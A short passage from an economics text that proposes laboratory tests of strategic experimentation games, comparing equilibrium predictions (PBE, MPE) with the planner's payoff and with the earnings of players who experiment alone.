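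Gradual news would also allow a fairer test of the best PBE, which in theory can then match the planner's payoff. An experimenter could choose the parameters so that players lose more than a few cents by playing an MPE instead. The predictions about final exit and about players who can prove or withhold their results need separate experiments.

Researchers could test whether each player gains, and not just the average player, by randomly assigning who experiments first and comparing that person's earnings with those of someone playing alone. In the one-try game, the first mover should earn no more than the lone player. When several tries are worthwhile and the players take turns, both should earn more than the lone player.
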